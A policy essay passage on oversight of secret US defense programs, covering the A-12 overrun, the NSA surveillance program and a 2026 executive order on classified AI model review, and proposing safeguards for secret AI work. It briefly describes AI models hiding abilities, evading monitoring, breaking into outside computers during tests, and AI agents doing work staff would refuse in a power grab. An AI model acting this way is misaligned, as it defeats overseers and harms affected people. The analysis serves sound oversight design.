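A commercial lab faces the same problem when it trains a coding assistant on its own software, which may contain its best training techniques. If the lab sells the assistant, customers can try to extract those techniques through its answers, and the lab's limit on outgoing data won't stop them because the answers are meant to go out. The lab should keep a separate version for its own staff and record which internal files went into each model, so it knows which compartments a stolen or published model would expose.

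## Overseeing a program that few people know about

A special access program (SAP) can keep its secrets and still waste billions of dollars or break the law. The people who could notice usually work for the manager responsible, and most outsiders don't know the program exists. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the few people given access to check on it.

### Who can see in

Under the Defense Department's 2024 policy, three internal bodies review SAPs. A working group handles proposals for new programs and changes to old ones. Its ten voting members each run the SAP office of some part of the department, while lawyers, budget officials and cost analysts take part without a vote. A review group tries to settle disagreements. Above it, the Deputy Secretary of Defense chairs an oversight committee of 20 senior officials, all from the department. The general counsel and the chief cost analyst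 are full members of this committee.

This arrangement should be good at catching two offices that are hiding the same invention from each other, but it is probably weaker at catching problems in a program that all the members want to succeed. It helps that recommendations to the Deputy Secretary have to include the views of members who disagreed.

The department's inspector general sits on none of the three bodies but can audit SAPs. The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit that touches sensitive operations or intelligence, and the inspector general then has to tell Congress. The President can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once, including the Defense Department's.

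Congress gets its access from section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1987. It requires the department to report every year on its SAPs and their costs to the Armed Services committees of the House and Senate and the defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations committees. The department also has to justify each new program and wait 30 days after notifying these committees before starting it. For a waived program, the Secretary can leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security, but still has to give that information, and the reason for omitting it, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

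The Department of Defense's instruction on managing special access programs specifies who in Congress can see what information. The totals below are rough and based on recent committee sizes.

| Type of SAP | What the public can learn | Who in Congress may see the details | About how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That it exists, and usually its budget | All members of the defense committees, and a few staff | 120 legislators and a dozen staff |
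| Unacknowledged | Nothing | The same people | The same |
| Waived | Nothing | The chair, senior minority member, staff directors and one security manager of each committee | 8 legislators and 12 staff |

If a program concerns intelligence, the two intelligence committees also have a say, which brings the total for a waived program to about 30.

The 120 legislators have less power than their number suggests, because their personal staff can't get access. Each committee gets one cleared staff member from each party, and the four party leaders in Congress can nominate one each. Those dozen people have to cover every SAP that isn't waived. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can help, but the department gives them access one project at a time and normally consults the committees' leaders first.

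Congress also has trouble checking for programs that nobody has told it about. In 2023 a former intelligence officer, David Grusch, told a House subcommittee that officials were hiding programs to study recovered alien craft. A Pentagon office reported in 2024 that it had found no evidence for his claim. The office was probably right, but legislators had to rely largely on the Pentagon's search of its own files.

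A secret AI project might avoid the 30-day wait. The department's instruction applies the wait to new "umbrellas", the broadest kind of SAP, which the department expects to be rare. Officials would more likely put an AI project in a compartment under an existing umbrella. The instruction requires them to notify the committees of such a change but doesn't require them to wait. But it also counts every compartment as a SAP, so a committee could reasonably argue that the law requires the 30 days anyway.

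### The A-12: who knew about the overrun

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers, as a special access program. The contract capped the government's payments at about $4.8 billion, and the companies had to cover anything above that. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was in good shape. About five weeks later the companies told the Navy that they would exceed the cap by more than they could afford, that the first flight would be late, and that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, after the government had spent more than $2 billion without getting an aircraft.

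A Navy lawyer, Chester Paul Beach, investigated how this could have surprised Cheney. He found that the contractors' cost reports had shown the trouble growing for many months. A cost analyst had given the Navy's program manager a range of estimates, and the manager had relied on the low end. These people all had access to the program. Beach blamed a culture in which officers felt pressure to defend their programs, and he expected similar failures elsewhere unless that culture changed.

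Ordinary incentives therefore explain most of the concealment. The Navy badly wanted the aircraft, and Cheney was reviewing which aircraft programs to cut. The contractors had promised a price they couldn't meet and hoped to renegotiate it. The same thing has happened in programs that weren't secret. In 1968 the Air Force was playing down an overrun of about $2 billion on the C-5A, a transport aircraft. Then Ernest Fitzgerald, a Pentagon cost specialist, confirmed the figure to a congressional committee, and the Air Force soon abolished his job.

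Secrecy matters more to whether someone can do what Fitzgerald did. A senator could invite him to testify in public, and reporters could print his answer. An analyst on the A-12 could have discussed the program only with people who had access, most of whom worked in it or its chain of command.

The access limits may also have contributed to the overrun. The contractors claimed that the government had wrongly withheld extensive knowledge of stealth from other secret programs, such as the B-2. Outsiders can't judge this claim because the government said that litigating it would reveal military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that the courts couldn't resolve the dispute and left both sides roughly where they stood. The case ended in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, when the companies' successors agreed to provide $400 million in aircraft and services.

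An AI company under contract to the government could face the same temptation over safety test results. If its model did badly just before a funding decision, its managers could look for a more lenient way to score it. An overseer who saw only the summary would not know they had done this, so overseers need the raw scores.

### One lawyer for a surveillance program

On October 4, 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without warrants, and to collect bulk records of telephone calls and internet traffic. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act appeared to forbid much of this, so the program's legality depended on an argument that the President could override the Act in wartime. The inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence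 published an account of the program in July 2009.

For the first year and a half, only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI had access to the program. They were Attorney General John Ashcroft, an intelligence lawyer named James Baker, and John Yoo, a deputy in the office that gives the executive branch its binding legal advice. Yoo wrote the legal opinions alone. His boss, Jay Bybee, couldn't review them because he didn't know about the program. Ashcroft complained that his deputy and chief of staff had no access either.

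Yoo's opinions had faults that a colleague might have caught. He didn't discuss the Supreme Court's leading case on the President's power in wartime, and he described parts of the program inaccurately. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer. After Yoo left in May 2003, his successor on the program, Patrick Philbin, soon found problems with the opinions. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office that October, agreed. By March 2004 the department was refusing to certify part of the program as legal.

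On March 10, two White House officials went to the hospital where Ashcroft was seriously ill and asked him to approve the program. He refused, and the President renewed it anyway the next day. James Comey, then the deputy attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, prepared to resign, and the President changed the program within days. A few additional lawyers had found the problem in less than a year, after one lawyer had raised no serious objection in over a year and a half.

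Each authorization of the program lasted around 45 days, and Bush renewed it more than 40 times. For each renewal, officials had to attach a new assessment of the terrorist threat. Some staff called these assessments the "scary memos". Expiry dates do little to limit a program if the people who want it also write the case for extending it.

The program also grew large despite its secrecy. About 3,000 people had received access by early 2007, according to a draft history by the NSA's inspector general that Snowden leaked. The White House restricted access much more tightly for people who might have objected than for those who ran the program. Goldsmith later wrote that before he arrived, even the NSA's lawyers weren't allowed to read the Justice Department's legal analysis.

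Officials briefed Congress, but usually only the leaders of the intelligence committees. The inspectors general counted 17 briefings before the *New York Times* exposed the program in December 2005 and about 32 in the thirteen months afterward. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't consult staff or lawyers and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy of the letter in a safe, and the program continued.

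### What judges and the civil liberties board found

In May 2006 the special surveillance court took over authorizing the bulk collection of telephone records, under a law that let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Unlike the congressional leaders, the judges could say no. But the court heard only from the government, and it didn't write or publish a full legal explanation of the program until 2013.

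The court also relied on the NSA's description of its own system. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against an alert list of nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the court's standard. Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had systematically violated the court's rules, and for a time he made it seek approval for each search. The agency explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. Because knowledge was divided among specialists, nobody could give the court an accurate account.

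After Snowden's leak, outsiders could examine the program. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, concluded that the collection had no sound legal basis. The board had access to classified files but couldn't identify one threat to the United States where the records had made a concrete difference. Two of the five members disagreed with the legal conclusion, and supporters of the program argued that ruling out a domestic link to a foreign plot was useful even when it stopped no attack.

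In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorized collection on this scale, and Congress ended it the next month. In 2020 a second appeals court also found that the program had been illegal. President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

Some cleared overseers had known about the problem years earlier. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew that was wrong, but he couldn't say so without revealing the program. A committee can pass secret instructions and withhold funding, but a senator who is outvoted on the committee can do neither, and can't appeal to the voters.

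### A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework

The nearest AI case is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, though it doesn't create a SAP. The order requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials.

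The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help choose those partners. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. Under the order, nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

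The government says it wants both innovation and security, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents Trump's AI executive order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The danger was already clear in April, when a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

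The order doesn't explain why the benchmark has to be classified, but there are good reasons. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Published questions could also end up in training data, which would make the results worthless.

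Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend, and most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed sources. Officials previewed it to invited companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, only a few employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it. The security terms resemble the insider controls described earlier, but they protect the model, and Axios reports no way for an outsider to check the reviewers.

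Hickok lists what the order leaves out:

- an unclassified summary for Congress
- a role for the GAO
- a way to get the criteria or results through a freedom of information request

She also points out that a developer's own staff may not learn how their model scored if they lack clearances.

If the Defense Department had set up the review as a special access program, the defense committees would have received notice, a justification and a yearly report, and GAO staff could have sought access. Members of the intelligence committees may still ask about the NSA's part, since the agency has to keep them informed of its intelligence activities. But officials could argue that scoring a company's model isn't an intelligence activity.

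Other critics worry about how the government might use the review. The order doesn't say how long trusted partners keep their early access or when anyone else gets the model. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that a developer and the government might never agree to release a model, leaving only the government and a few partners with access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use such powers against companies it is in conflict with.

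*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. These events don't prove that officials threatened OpenAI, but OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its product for weeks, so officials wouldn't have needed to threaten it.

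The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, who also wrote the think tank's article. There have been a few developments since the start of August:

- **Open models.** On August 4 officials told companies that they were considering whether to extend the framework to models whose weights anyone can download, as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported.
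- **Calls to publish.** In September a coalition from the left and right asked for the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the big companies knew rules that their smaller rivals didn't.
- **Company audits.** On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an internal team to check them, and outside audits.
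- **Dates for the audits.** On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord gives the companies' models more scrutiny, but the companies hire the auditors, and the announced milestones don't include a report to Congress. It also doesn't make the government's own review more transparent. Officials could partly do that without revealing any test questions. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know whether they are likely to face review. The White House could also publish how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took,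 and who the trusted partners are.

### What a secret AI program would owe its overseers

If officials put frontier AI work in a special access program, the existing rules would provide some of the necessary oversight. But those rules are designed for secret weapons and operations, and an AI model can also behave in ways its makers didn't intend.

| Duty | What SAP rules already supply | What an AI program should add |
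|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | The Pentagon's testing and cost offices, and the GAO for particular projects | Specialists who can test models themselves and see the raw results |
| Incident reports | Notice of serious security breaches to senior officials | Reports of what the model did, sent outside the program too |
| A channel for whistleblowers | The inspector general, and Congress with restrictions | A direct route to named people in Congress |
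| An end date | A yearly review, written criteria for closing, and a limit on undecided projects | Automatic expiry unless an outsider agrees to renew |

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation chooses which weapons SAPs to oversee, and his office reports to Congress every year. But in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense cut the office's staff by about half, and testing a frontier model requires skills that few people have. A program could clear a few specialists from outside the department and the AI company, and reserve billets for them so that a manager can't exclude them by claiming the access list is full.

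The specialists would add some risk of a leak. In the earlier example of a five-compartment lab, adding five evaluators with full access raises a foreign service's chance of stealing everything from about 27 to about 30 percent. Evaluators who test the model without learning how the lab trained it would add less risk.

Incident reports under SAP rules move up within the department and mostly concern leaks. An AI program also has to report cases in which a model hides its abilities, evades its monitoring or attacks a system. Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests. If a model in a SAP did that, the program might not be able to tell the victim what happened, and the victim would have to repair its systems without knowing what to look for. The program could send the victim a tearline with the time, method and affected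 machines.

The report should also go quickly to someone who isn't responsible for the program. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A contractor probably couldn't report a classified incident to the state, so moving work into a SAP could remove that duty.

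Whistleblowing is the hardest duty to arrange under these rules. Suppose Dr. Lin, the contractor researcher whom officials vetted earlier, discovers that her manager dropped the hardest questions from a safety test before sending the results to the Pentagon. She can go to the inspector general, whose office has cleared staff. But department policy bars contractor employees from giving SAP material to members of Congress or congressional staff without approval from the director of the central SAP office, who helps run the system she is complaining about. Government employees only have to notify that office.

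Federal law protects defense contractors' employees from retaliation when they report gross mismanagement or dangers to public safety. Dr. Lin might still worry about her clearance, because an official can suspend her access on security grounds and the real motive may be hard to prove. A 2012 directive from President Obama forbids using clearances to punish people who report through the proper channels.

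Complaints can stall even in a protected channel. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found it credible and urgent, so by law it should have reached Congress within days. The acting Director of National Intelligence held it for weeks on the Justice Department's advice, and Congress received it only after the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed.

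The program could avoid some of this by granting the director's approval once, in advance, for everyone it admits. Each read-in would then end with the names of a cleared investigator and a cleared staff member on each committee. The program should also need the inspector general's agreement before it suspends anyone who has recently complained. This would make it harder to remove a spy who files a complaint as cover, so the rule should let officers limit the person's access to files while the inspector general decides.

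The SAP rules are strongest on end dates. A proposal must include criteria for closing the program, and a new project that gets no decision within 210 days moves automatically toward termination unless a senior official waives the limit. After that, though, officials decide each year whether to continue the program, and they are mostly the ones who approved it. The department expects to abolish umbrellas and compartments only rarely. When it closes a SAP, it can archive the contents, which keep their old protections.

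An AI program could instead expire after a year unless the evaluators have reported and someone outside the program has agreed to renew it. The 45-day renewals of the surveillance program show why outside agreement is needed. The secrecy should expire along with the funding, except for items that officials list individually, such as working attacks on a model's safeguards.

### Whether secrecy concentrates power

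Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the access list. In the Defense Department, the law limits that power but leaves much of it with the Deputy Secretary, who approves SAPs for new kinds of secrets, chairs the committee that reviews them, and can decide whether more legislators get access to a waived program. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects to giving a legislator from another committee access to an ordinary SAP, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides.

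Courts often can't act as a check on secret programs. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their communications, since its surveillance targets were secret. Secrecy had also hampered the A-12 contractors in court, though in a different way.

AI could make secret programs even harder to oversee by reducing the number of people they need. The surveillance program needed about 3,000 insiders, and several objected, threatened to resign or talked to reporters. Tom Davidson and two colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups that people who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI could remove this need. A secret program might give a few leaders sole use of the best models and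 let AI agents do work that staff might have refused.

In a smaller and more immediate example from the Center for American Progress, an administration could, under an unpublished framework, name its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't tell if it did because the list is secret.

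There is also a case for using a special access program. Publishing a dangerous model gives power to people who answer to no one in the United States, including criminals and hostile governments. A private company that keeps a powerful model to itself also concentrates power, and no committee of Congress has access to the model. A special access program would give access to at least eight legislators and an inspector general. But Congress's strongest check on a bad program is to cut its funding, and that threat would mean little to a lab that raises its money from investors.

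Most of the danger comes from hiding who may use a model and what they may ask it to do, and a program can publish or share that information without helping a thief. The overseers should be able to read the model's standing instructions and a log of which offices used it and for what purpose, so they can see whether someone ordered it to favor a party or a company. The log should be stored where the program's leaders can't edit it, and the committees should choose their own cleared technical advisers to read it, which Rockefeller couldn't do in 2003.
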